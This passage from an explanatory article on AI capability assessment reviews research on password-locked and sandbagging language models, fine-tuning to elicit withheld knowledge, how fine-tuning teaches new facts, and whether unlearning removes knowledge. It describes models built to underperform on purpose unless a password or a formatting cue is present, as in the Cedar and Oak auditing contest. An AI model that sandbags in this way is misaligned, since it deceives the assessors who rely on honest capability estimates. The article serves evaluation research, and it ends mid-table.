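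For an exam with one-letter answers, the answer key avoids both problems. For written answers, the researchers also tried reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and they trained it on 64 of the best attempts. This recovered most of the performance on both coding tasks. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, and so rarely produced a solution worth rewarding. Reinforcement learning failed when a locked model gave random output by default, because there were no good attempts to reward.

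Fine-tuning first on a few mediocre demonstrations often sped up the reinforcement learning that followed. But in some of the runs The Decoder described, reinforcement learning partly undid the gains from SFT.

### Whether real hidden knowledge would be harder to reach

Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock created by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models of 18 million parameters on an artificial task. Each problem gave the model four digits and a list of simple functions to apply to them in order. They created the poor answers by replacing 16 of the 32 functions with ones that left the digits unchanged.

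Some of these models learned the task first and were locked later by fine-tuning. Others learned the task and the lock together from the start, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. Among the models locked by fine-tuning, those trained on more locking data were harder to unlock. Every model unlocked with a fairly small number of demonstrations.

Applying these numbers directly to a science exam would be a stretch, but if the same ratio held, an exam that would otherwise need 300 training questions would need 600 to 1,200, which is more than the whole chemistry part of WMDP contains. An assessor who used 300 could then mistake a partly unlocked model for one that lacks the knowledge.

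Another result suggests that the main locks were fairly shallow. As a check, the researchers trained locked models on the weak model's poor answers, which should have left the scores unchanged, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the recovery may therefore come from training disturbing the lock, whatever the examples contain. This effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, and it was strongest when training lasted four times as long, so it can't explain most of the main result.

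In one variation, the lock depended on language and notation instead of a password. The model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. A few correct Spanish solutions were enough to restore its performance, even though it had never seen a good answer in that form while it was being locked.

A more serious limitation is that most of the models had practised giving good answers just before or during the locking, so those answers were easy to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that models without such recent practice may need many more examples, and that their results are weaker evidence about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. A chemical fact that appeared a few times in pretraining might be harder to bring out than a skill the model has just rehearsed. Facts that a developer has tried to remove by unlearning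 are a separate case, since unlearning may have damaged the knowledge as well as hidden it.

Krasheninnikov took the results as a slight reason to worry less about sandbagging, particularly when good demonstrations are available. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) supports his comparison of methods. It also used password-locked models, some more robust than the originals, and found that fine-tuning worked best. Putting solved examples in the prompt or writing the beginning of the model's answer worked moderately well, and altering the model's internal activations was ineffective. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) showed that fine-tuning can be less effective on models deliberately built to resist training.

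### Training on one subject and testing on another

Assessors may not have good training questions on the exact subject of the test, particularly if it is dangerous. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and measured how much they improved on the others. They divided the mathematics problems by topic and, in a separate experiment, by difficulty. They grouped the MMLU subjects into science and engineering, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else. They also locked one model on both coding and mathematics and trained it on only one of the two.

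In mathematics, training on one domain fully unlocked the others. On MMLU, training on one domain usually worked about as well as training on all of them, although results varied between domains. Training on coding also unlocked mathematics, and vice versa. The last two results surprised the authors. One explanation they offer is that the general idea of a true answer is more prominent in the model than the idea of a true answer in biology, so training on law can restore honest answers in biology too.

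In a harder version of the test, each domain had its own password, so the password for law didn't unlock biology. Training on one domain still unlocked the others about as well as before. But even before that training, these locks were less reliable than the earlier ones. The models did somewhat better without a password and somewhat worse with one, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart.

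In another variation, the researchers left one domain out of the locking and later used it for the elicitation training. The paper's main text describes this as not very effective, while its appendix reports that it took about as many examples as usual. Both can be true if the researchers had hoped to need fewer examples. The lock had spread to the omitted domain, so the model was already withholding good answers there, and training on that domain was no easier than training on any other.

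In all of these experiments, the model underperformed on both the training and test questions. An assessor can't assume the same of a model that sandbags more selectively.

### What one demonstration did in the auditing contest

The contest run by Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, included both kinds of model. Cedar underperformed on many tasks unless a password was present, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Both were built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is about ten times the size of the models in the 2024 experiments, and had learned to imitate a real 8-billion-parameter model.

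In the second phase of the contest, the investigators could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations per test. They used one, because they expected fewer demonstrations to improve innocent models less and so cause fewer false alarms. Each demonstration was a transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a problem that the model had struggled with. They trained the model on it for many epochs and kept the version that improved most on the test.

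The table shows the results that the paper gives figures for, each from training on a single demonstration. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning puzzles, BigCodeBench tests code completion, and GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in advanced science.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak (sandbags on hacking only) | Hacking | Hacking | +36 |
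| Oak | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Hard | +7 |
| Oak | BIG-Bench Hard | Hacking | 0 |
| Cedar (sandbags broadly) | GPQA Diamond | Hacking | +17 |
| Cedar | GPQA Diamond | Tic-tac-toe | +41 |
| Baobab (innocent) | GPQA Diamond | GPQA Diamond | +10 |
| Reference model (innocent) | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Hard | +10 |
| Reference model | BigCodeBench | BIG-Bench Hard | +10 |

Training on the test's own task worked for both sandbaggers. Cedar scored above its password-unlocked score every time, and it gained most on the tasks where it had been holding back most. Oak's result came from an experiment run after the contest. The 36 points equal about 28 of the 78 hacking challenges, compared with about ten that the password unlocked.

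A higher score after training isn't proof of sandbagging, because models that aren't sandbagging can improve too. The reference model, which had no lock, gained ten points on the puzzles from one demonstration of solving them, and the same ten points from one demonstration of writing code. Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommended that developers look into on-distribution training as a way to remove it.

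Part of these gains may be luck. The investigators kept the best of several versions, and each version's score has some random error. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If three versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average. Versions from the same training run make many of the same mistakes, so the overestimate is probably smaller. Overestimating is the safer error for an upper bound, but an assessor who wants an accurate estimate should choose the version on one set of questions and report its score on another.

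The paper's summary calls training on a different task ineffective, but its detailed results support that only for Oak. For Cedar, one demonstration from any task except tic-tac-toe improved performance on the others.

The difference is probably due to how the two locks worked. Cedar underperformed by default, so training on demonstrations from nearly any task penalised the underperformance. Oak sandbagged when the prompt indented the list of available software tools by the usual four spaces, but not when it indented the list by two. The reasoning puzzles involved no tools, so they didn't activate Oak's lock, and training on them had no sandbagging to penalise.

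Anti-refusal training failed with both sandbaggers in the contest, and it did no better when the researchers tried other settings afterwards. Teaching a model to accept requests doesn't necessarily help if it already accepts them but answers poorly.

These models, too, may have been easier to unlock than a real sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues trained them directly to underperform, almost as a reflex. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might adapt to attempts at elicitation, but it might also be easier to catch because its reasoning could reveal what it was doing.

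### Why one study needed hundreds of examples and the other needed one

The answer format accounts for most of the difference. The training target for MMLU in the 2024 experiments was a single letter, whereas in the contest it was a whole transcript, even for the multiple-choice science exam, where the models reasoned in writing before choosing an option. The contest therefore resembles the long-answer tasks of 2024, on which one demonstration was also often enough.

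Model size could also matter. A 70-billion-parameter model that can already follow instructions might need fewer examples than a 7-billion-parameter one, but this is a guess, because neither study varied size while keeping everything else the same. Size can't be the main explanation, because the number of examples in the 2024 experiments rose from one or a few to a few hundred while the locked models stayed at about 7 billion parameters.

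The teams also chose their problems differently. The investigators in the contest picked one that the model found hard, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues sampled theirs from their training split. A well-chosen problem may reveal more about the difference between a good answer and a poor one. But both teams had a leading model of the time write long demonstrations (one used GPT-4, the other Claude Opus 4), and the MMLU demonstrations were correct answer letters. Better demonstrations therefore can't explain why MMLU needed so many.

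Neither study shows that one example is enough to bring out many withheld facts on a knowledge exam. In the contest, Cedar was the only model that sandbagged on the science exam, and only by 5 to 10 points. The large recoveries were on other kinds of task. GPQA Diamond tests reasoning as well as knowledge, and the demonstration may have improved the reasoning.

For an exam with one-letter answers, a few hundred training questions is the more cautious choice. An assessor can check whether that is enough by training on 50, 100, 200 and 400 questions. If the score is still rising at 400, the model may know more than its score shows, but it may also be learning new facts from the added questions. A flat score is more reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a lock that the training questions never activated.

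Training on written explanations instead of single answer letters could reduce the number of examples needed, since each explanation provides much more information. But explanations can also teach the model facts that help it on the test. An explanation of why bromine is a red-brown liquid might help it answer a held-out question about iodine, and the assessor couldn't then tell whether it had known the answer before training. Single letters are a less efficient way to elicit what a model knows, but they teach it much less about the subject.

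### What makes a task close enough

An assessor who can't train on questions from the test pool needs a related task that is close enough for the training to carry over but doesn't contain the test's answers. The two studies suggest that the subject alone is a poor guide to closeness. Training on coding unlocked mathematics in the 2024 experiments, but training on reasoning puzzles did not improve hacking in the contest, where the lock depended on a detail of formatting. In the successful cases, the model was withholding its ability on the training examples too.

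Suppose a model answers ordinary biology questions as well as it can and underperforms only when a question looks relevant to weapons. Training it on the biology questions in MMLU would correct little, because the model already gives its best answers to them. Its score on WMDP might stay low even after training on several hundred correctly answered questions, and the assessor could mistake that low score for ignorance.

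A good related task should therefore match the test in anything that might lead a model to withhold. That includes:

- the topic, down to the narrow areas that matter most for the decision;
- how dangerous the questions appear;
- the form of the answer, such as a single letter or a written explanation;
- the instructions, tools and layout that surround the question.

Matching the test's difficulty seems less important. In the mathematics experiments, training on problems of one difficulty also unlocked performance at the others, which is useful if experts can write easy questions more cheaply or publish them more safely. But the locked models in those experiments withheld correct answers at every level of difficulty. A model that withheld only on hard questions would answer the easy ones correctly from the start, so training on them would again have nothing to correct.

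An assessor can roughly check whether the training questions are close enough to the test by scoring the model on them before fine-tuning. If the model gets 85% of them right but only 40% of the test, the training set probably doesn't trigger whatever is lowering the test score. The test may also be harder, so the assessor would need to compare other models' scores on both sets before drawing a conclusion. If the model's scores on both sets are similarly low, and other models also score about the same on both, the training set is a more plausible stand-in for the test.

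On-distribution training avoids most of this guesswork. When the exam is private or too small to split, question writers can produce a second set from the same topic list, template and instructions. They would have to avoid repeating the exam's facts in different words.

A training example can also be too close to the test. In the contest, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe raised most models, including innocent ones, to nearly 100%. The computer opponent responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves, even though the demonstration and the test games were formally different items. If a chemistry exam has ten questions about the same compound, a random split could cause the same problem, because the answer to a training question may reveal the answer to a test question.

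## How readily fine-tuning teaches new facts

Fine-tuning a model on a billion tokens of virology papers would probably raise its score on a virology exam even if it had known no virology before. A high score after fine-tuning might therefore reflect the training data more than what the model already knew. How much this matters depends on how quickly SFT teaches the model new facts and whether the test covers them.

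SFT can raise an exam score in three ways. It can teach the model the format, such as answering the bromine question with a single letter. It can make a stored fact easier to retrieve, so that a model that read about bromine in pretraining but usually picked the wrong option now picks the right one. It can also store a fact the model never had, which produces taught knowledge. An assessor looking for hidden knowledge wants only the first two effects.

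### Grading facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, compared how fast a model learns answers it already knows with how fast it learns new ones. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" Before any fine-tuning, they put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen solved examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

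- HighlyKnown (24% of questions): the most likely answer was right in all ten prompts.
- MaybeKnown (23%): the most likely answer was right in some of the prompts.
- WeaklyKnown (17%): the most likely answer was always wrong, but at least one random sample was right.
- Unknown (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

An ordinary exam takes one answer from one prompt, so it would miss the WeaklyKnown facts and some of the MaybeKnown ones. These two categories, which make up 40% of the questions, are where SFT can reveal knowledge that the exam misses.

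The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. When they made up half of the training set, its score on questions outside that set typically peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. By then it correctly answered most of the training questions it had known beforehand, but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had learned them all.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time. The table shows the percentage of held-out questions that some of these models answered correctly at the early peak and after 50 epochs.

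| Trained only on | Stopped | All questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | At the peak | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| MaybeKnown | At the peak | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Unknown | At the peak | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Unknown | After 50 epochs | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

The last column is reassuring for assessors, because even after the model had learned about 6,000 new facts, it could answer only 3.2% of the held-out questions in the Unknown category. SFT had taught it the answers in the training set but almost nothing about the answers in the test. But these facts were isolated, so knowing where one town is doesn't help the model locate another. Questions in a chemistry exam overlap more, which can leak answers from the training set into the test.

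The MaybeKnown column shows stored facts becoming easier to retrieve. Training on MaybeKnown examples instead of HighlyKnown ones raised the score on MaybeKnown questions from 60.1% to 69.9%. The model still couldn't retrieve most WeaklyKnown facts, so a score measured after fine-tuning can still miss weakly stored knowledge.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the strongest models in its tests had stored over 95% of the facts in its benchmark, and that their main difficulty was recalling those facts. If the same is true of specialist subjects, most of what SFT adds to a leading model's score on held-out questions would come from knowledge the model already had. That assumption is doubtful for a dangerous subject, because the developer may have kept it out of the training data.

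### When learning new facts lowers the score

After 50 epochs on Unknown facts, the model's accuracy on HighlyKnown questions had dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. It was now giving false answers to questions it had reliably got right before. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the results from all their training mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

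Here *N* is the number of training examples, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half of the training set is unknown to the model, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. That falls to 36.4% once it has learned the unknown examples too.

This problem is likely to arise with a hard exam, because the model won't know many of the training answers. Training for too long would then make the fine-tuned score too low to be an upper bound. The simplest remedy is to test the model on a separate validation set after each epoch and stop when its score peaks. Gekhman and colleagues found that the unknown examples made almost no difference up to that point. They also found that leaving those examples out of the training set avoided most of the drop in score.

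A third remedy, changing the answers to Unknown training questions to "I don't know", suits developers better than assessors. It raised the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model attempted only 58.7% of the questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell to about 36%.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a similar trade-off when they trained a small model only on claims it could already recall. Its answers about 500 people, places and other subjects became more accurate, but the number of correct claims fell from 8,059 to 6,157 and refusals rose from 2 to 55. Such training makes a model more trustworthy for users, but an assessor estimating a ceiling should have the model attempt every question.

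Gekhman and colleagues had tested only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, as the model learned the question-and-answer format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers left out the Unknown facts.

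Kaplan and colleagues also separated learning the format from storing facts by updating only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freezing the rest. The model still learned the format, answering 95% of the known training questions correctly, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. With ordinary SFT, it learned 95% of them.

The researchers explain the forgetting as interference between new facts and similar old ones. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the invented names with random strings of characters, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This kind of interference would be worst on an exam about a narrow subject, which is full of similar names.

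### Obscure training facts can hide well-known ones

A fine-tuned score can be too low even if the model saw every fine-tuning fact in pretraining. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, showed this first in a simulation where they controlled the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on the facts the model had seen most often gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on those it had seen least.

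They attribute the difference to a shortcut. When asked for a person's occupation, a model can recall what it knows about that person, or ignore the name and give a common occupation such as "actor". If it barely remembers the people in its training examples, ignoring the names works about as well, so training strengthens that habit. The habit then carries over to people it does remember.

For a very simple model with one attention layer, Ghosal and colleagues proved that the answer goes wrong when

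$$\text{attention to the subject} \;\leq\; \frac{d}{S}$$

where *S* measures how strongly the model has stored the fact and *d* is a constant. A fact stored half as strongly needs twice as much attention on the name to survive. Fine-tuning on weakly stored facts shifts attention away from names in general, so other weakly stored facts are the first to disappear, although they remain in the weights.

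Real models showed the same pattern. In one experiment, the researchers built two training sets with the same kinds of question and the same three answers: USA, soccer and actor. The questions in one set were about famous subjects such as Chrysler, and those in the other were about obscure ones. The researchers tested only on questions with other answers, so a model couldn't score by repeating an answer from fine-tuning. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the famous subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. Without fine-tuning, it was 20.1%.

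On MMLU's history questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the half of the examples most familiar to it, and 55.6% after training on the other half. Corrected for guessing, those scores mean that it knew 49% or 41% of the answers, depending only on which half the researchers trained it on.

This result complicates the advice to match the training questions to the test. If an assessor trains only on the most obscure questions because they resemble the most worrying ones, the model may do worse on the worrying ones. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, training on well-known facts helped most with the less-known test facts. Training on a random half of the examples worked only slightly worse than training on the best-known half, so a random split of the exam is a reasonable compromise. Gekhman and colleagues similarly found that training on a natural mixture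 of categories did about as well at its peak as training on the best single category.

### What makes new facts stick

Leakage depends on how well a model can use a fact from one training example to answer a different question. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured this on five commercial models, using OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services. They trained the models on recent news, fictional people, changes to medical guidelines and new names for programming functions. They then tested the models with reworded training questions or questions that applied the same facts in a new setting. On average, the models correctly answered 37% of questions about new information and 19% of questions about updates to what they already knew.

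Google's two models, which barely learned even the training questions, lower these averages. The three OpenAI models alone averaged about 60% on new information and 25% on updates. The best of them, GPT-4o mini, correctly answered 98% of the reworded news questions. If a test question merely rewords a training question, a right answer may be almost no evidence of what the model knew before fine-tuning.

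Questions that required combining facts were much harder. No model got significantly better at identifying the heavier of two invented people after learning their weights. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes a related finding from earlier research, that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". At least for these models, then, reworded duplicates are a more serious source of leakage than facts from which a model would have to infer the answer.

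Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models to find out why some facts stick and others don't. In a first test, they trained Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 epochs on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended. It answered only 11% of exam questions about them. They then tested many combinations of conditions, and four patterns stood out:

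- **Form of the training data.** Question-and-answer pairs worked much better than articles containing the same facts. They even worked better when the test was to fill in a missing passage in an article.
- **Kind of fact.** Models learned numbers less well than categories. They usually got the order of magnitude right and the number wrong.
- **Number of facts.** Accuracy fell steadily from 20 facts to 200 and then 4,000, although the researchers increased the training data in proportion.
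- **Use of the fact.** Models often failed to use a new fact as a step in a longer argument, even when they could state it if asked directly.

Training on 20 facts in question-and-answer form produced accuracy above 90% in the best cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned almost nothing new in *FineTuneBench*, but its low scores probably reflect the default settings of Google's fine-tuning service more than a limit of the model. Assessors should be similarly cautious about concluding that a model can't learn a subject when it fails to do so through such a service.

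Even the favourable results required a lot of text. Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 characters of training data per fact, far more than a multiple-choice question contains. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used 200 to 300 short documents in each language for each invented entity, though it cites earlier work in which five restatements of a fact were enough.

As of 2026, training on documents is still a poor way to teach a model new facts. *KItCAT* (2026) reports about 22% accuracy on a dataset about companies after standard training on nine times the original amount of text, most of it paraphrases. A new training method reached about 27% from the original text alone. Becker and colleagues consider SFT poorly suited to teaching new knowledge, because a model needs extensive evidence to learn a fact reliably and SFT datasets are comparatively small.

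### Models that never read about the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested how much training it takes to teach a whole subject to a model that has never read about it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but they scored at chance on a version of WMDP's biology questions without the answer options.

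To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about the missing subject, going through them twice in 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to learning the subject throughout. By comparison, safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

In a second experiment, training on ordinary text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when a dangerous topic comes up. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The circuit-breaking models still had the knowledge, which almost any training could bring back, but the filtered models lacked it.

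These quantities are far larger than those in the elicitation experiments, where a few hundred questions with one-letter answers were enough to unlock a model on MMLU. If each question is about 100 tokens long, 300 questions make 30,000 tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues used about 10,000 times as many. Even if an assessor trained the model on the 300 questions ten times, O'Brien and colleagues would still have used about 1,000 times as many tokens.

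A few hundred exam questions are therefore very unlikely to teach a model of this kind a subject it had never been trained on. If its score on held-out questions rises from 30% to 70% after such brief training, and the training questions don't reveal the test answers, most of the new answers were probably already in the weights.

Smaller rises are harder to interpret. The filtered models learned from scientific documents, and Zhao and colleagues found that articles are one of the least effective ways to teach facts. Three hundred well-chosen questions could teach more per token, particularly if they resemble the test. A larger model, or one that already knows related science, might also learn faster or work out some of the missing answers. O'Brien and colleagues studied only one subject and one size of model, without instruction training.

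Multiple-choice scores can also rise without any knowledge of the subject, hidden or taught. The researchers altered the models' internal activations using a method they had tuned on 32 questions. This raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the version without answer options. They suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for choosing among options. An assessor's training questions might teach the same tricks, which alone could raise scores by a few points.

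### Whether taught knowledge should count

Suppose an assessor could establish that 10 points of a model's fine-tuned score came from facts it learned during fine-tuning. The assessor should subtract those points when estimating what the model knew before fine-tuning, but keep them when estimating what someone able to carry out the same training could make the model do.

If a model's weights are public or stolen, an assessment should also count any knowledge an attacker could afford to teach it. An attacker may be able to afford much more training than the brief SFT used to test what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. An assessor of an open model may therefore need to train it on the subject itself, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

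Data may limit an attacker more than computing power does. The WMDP questions and related datasets cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous data would probably be harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless stand-ins. But one group could pay for the data and publish the fine-tuned model for everyone else.

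The main argument against counting taught knowledge, even for open models, is that an attacker who has the training data already has the facts. They could read the documents or paste them into the prompt of any capable model. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Zhao and colleagues' finding that models rarely use newly taught facts in longer reasoning also suggests that such training adds less than the exam score implies. But the argument holds only if the attacker can find the right passage when they need it. An attacker who can't could still train a model on thousands of papers without understanding any of them, and then ask it questions.

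Users of a closed service that doesn't offer fine-tuning can't change the model's weights, so facts that fine-tuning teaches shouldn't count against the model. Including them would raise the upper bound unnecessarily.

A service that sells fine-tuning falls between these cases. Its customers can teach the model new facts, but only within the company's filters and settings, so the assessor should train the model through the same service. A developer that keeps its weights private but isn't confident it could stop a well-funded thief needs two upper-bound estimates, one for its users and another, probably higher, for the thief.

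## How to tell revealed knowledge from taught knowledge

Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Neither date helps anyone guess the other. If training a model on questions like the first makes it better at questions like the second, the new answers were probably already in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts of this kind to test whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only makes them harder to reach. An assessor has much the same question about any low score.

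### Training on some facts and testing on others

The test has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that share as little information as possible.
2. Split them at random into a training set *T* and a test set *V*.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the correct answers to *T*. Deeb and Roger call this retraining on *T*.
5. Score the model on *V*.

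If the unlearning only taught the model to withhold answers, training on *T* should reverse this and restore the answers to *V* as well. An assessor with a finished model can skip the third step, because whatever lowered the model's score has already happened.

Earlier tests measured how quickly a model regained unlearned facts when researchers trained it on those same facts. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows how quick this must be to suggest that the model had kept the facts, since a model can also learn new ones. If researchers instead train on some of the unlearned facts and test on others that can't be inferred from them, they can train for longer without teaching the model the answers to the test.

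They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | How they separated *T* from *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Random split |
| MMLU | General exam questions | By subject, with four groups of subjects in *T* and one in *V* |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Random split after removing related questions |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random birth years | Random split, after fine-tuning the model on the birthdays |

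WMDP needed filtering because some of its questions overlap. For example, two questions about the software in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee were almost identical. Deeb and Roger first used keywords to remove questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns. They then used an OpenAI model to measure how similar the remaining questions were, and removed those too close to another. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They didn't use the chemistry questions.

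The filter was so strict that most of the questions it removed were probably harmless. An exam with a quarter as many questions has about twice the margin of error, so an assessor may prefer to keep related questions and put them in the same part of the split, much as Deeb and Roger did with the MMLU subjects.

Filtering can't make this design work for skills such as coding. Practice on one programming exercise helps with the next, so an assessor can't divide the skill into independent facts. A rise in a model's score on held-out exercises could come from hidden ability or from the practice itself.

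### A definition of removed knowledge

Deeb and Roger define removal using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights after its original training, and *U* the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

If unlearning has removed a fact, the model's weights contain no information about it. Deeb and Roger use the example of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The correct year is 1948, but imagine a world where it was 1949 and the model learned that instead. If unlearning has removed the year, the weights in the two worlds won't differ in any predictable way.

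The definition works only for facts that people can't guess from general knowledge. For example, someone who knows what the organisation does could tell that it wasn't founded a million years ago without having learned the real date.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on *V* as a substitute. A standard result called Fano's inequality shows what accuracy can establish. If all four options are equally likely to be correct and a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly, the information it has about each answer is on average at least

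$$2 - H(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3 \ \text{ bits}, \qquad H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

Knowing the answer to a four-option question for certain takes 2 bits of information. An accuracy of 60% requires at least 0.4 bits per question, and if the training questions didn't supply that information, it must have come from the weights. Guessing scores 25% on average and requires no information. A high score on *V* is therefore evidence of stored knowledge, but a score at chance doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a different kind of training might still bring it out.

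To compare methods, Deeb and Roger calculate a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{Acc}_V\big(R_T(U(\theta))\big)}{\text{Acc}_V\big(R_T(\theta)\big)}$$

*R* with the subscript *T* means retraining on *T*, and Acc with the subscript *V* means accuracy on *V*. The rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. A rate of 100% means unlearning removed nothing that the test could detect.

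The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 60%, a model that has lost every fact still scores about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. After correcting for guessing, the unlearned model would know 79% as many answers as the original.

### What came back after unlearning

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, trained on four parts (628 questions) and tested on the fifth, then repeated this with a different test part. They compared three unlearning methods:

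- **Gradient difference** raises the loss on the facts to forget while lowering it on other text.
- **RMU** (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, disrupts the model's internal activations on the text to forget.
- **Random incorrect answers** trains the model on statements of the wrong answers.

They used plain sentences to make the model unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it. They also limited the strength of each method so that the model's score on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

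For the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower the model's score on other knowledge to 25%, retraining restored much of its performance on the Years questions.

For the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a 35% recovery rate means an accuracy of about 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that experiments with invented facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

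The birthday result also depended on a few duplicate names in the data. In an earlier version, these names appeared with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts after unlearning. After a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and replace the duplicates, retraining failed to recover most of the birthdays with two of the methods.

#### Birthdays hidden on purpose

A low score on *V* could mean that the facts are gone or that the test is too weak to find them. To check the test, Deeb and Roger built a model in which the birthdays were hidden but still present. They first froze the second half of its layers and trained it on the birthdays until it answered with 98% accuracy, so the facts were stored in the first half. They then froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second.

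The researchers also trained the model to forget some birthdays while keeping others from the same dataset. Its score fell to 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget but remained at 82% on the rest. Retraining on *T* quickly raised the lower score to 83%. The test can therefore find facts that a model hides selectively, at least when researchers have trained it to hide them in this way.

Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make later fine-tuning harder. After they tried many learning rates and training lengths, the protected model scored as well as the original did after fine-tuning. An assessor who tried only one setting might have missed this.

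### When the score stays low

Newer unlearning methods do better on this test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with RMU and with their own method, which they combined with two earlier techniques. The table gives scores on *V* and, in brackets, the share of the original knowledge, corrected for guessing.

| Dataset | Original model | RMU | RMU, then retraining | New method | New method, then retraining |
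|---|---|---|---|---|---|
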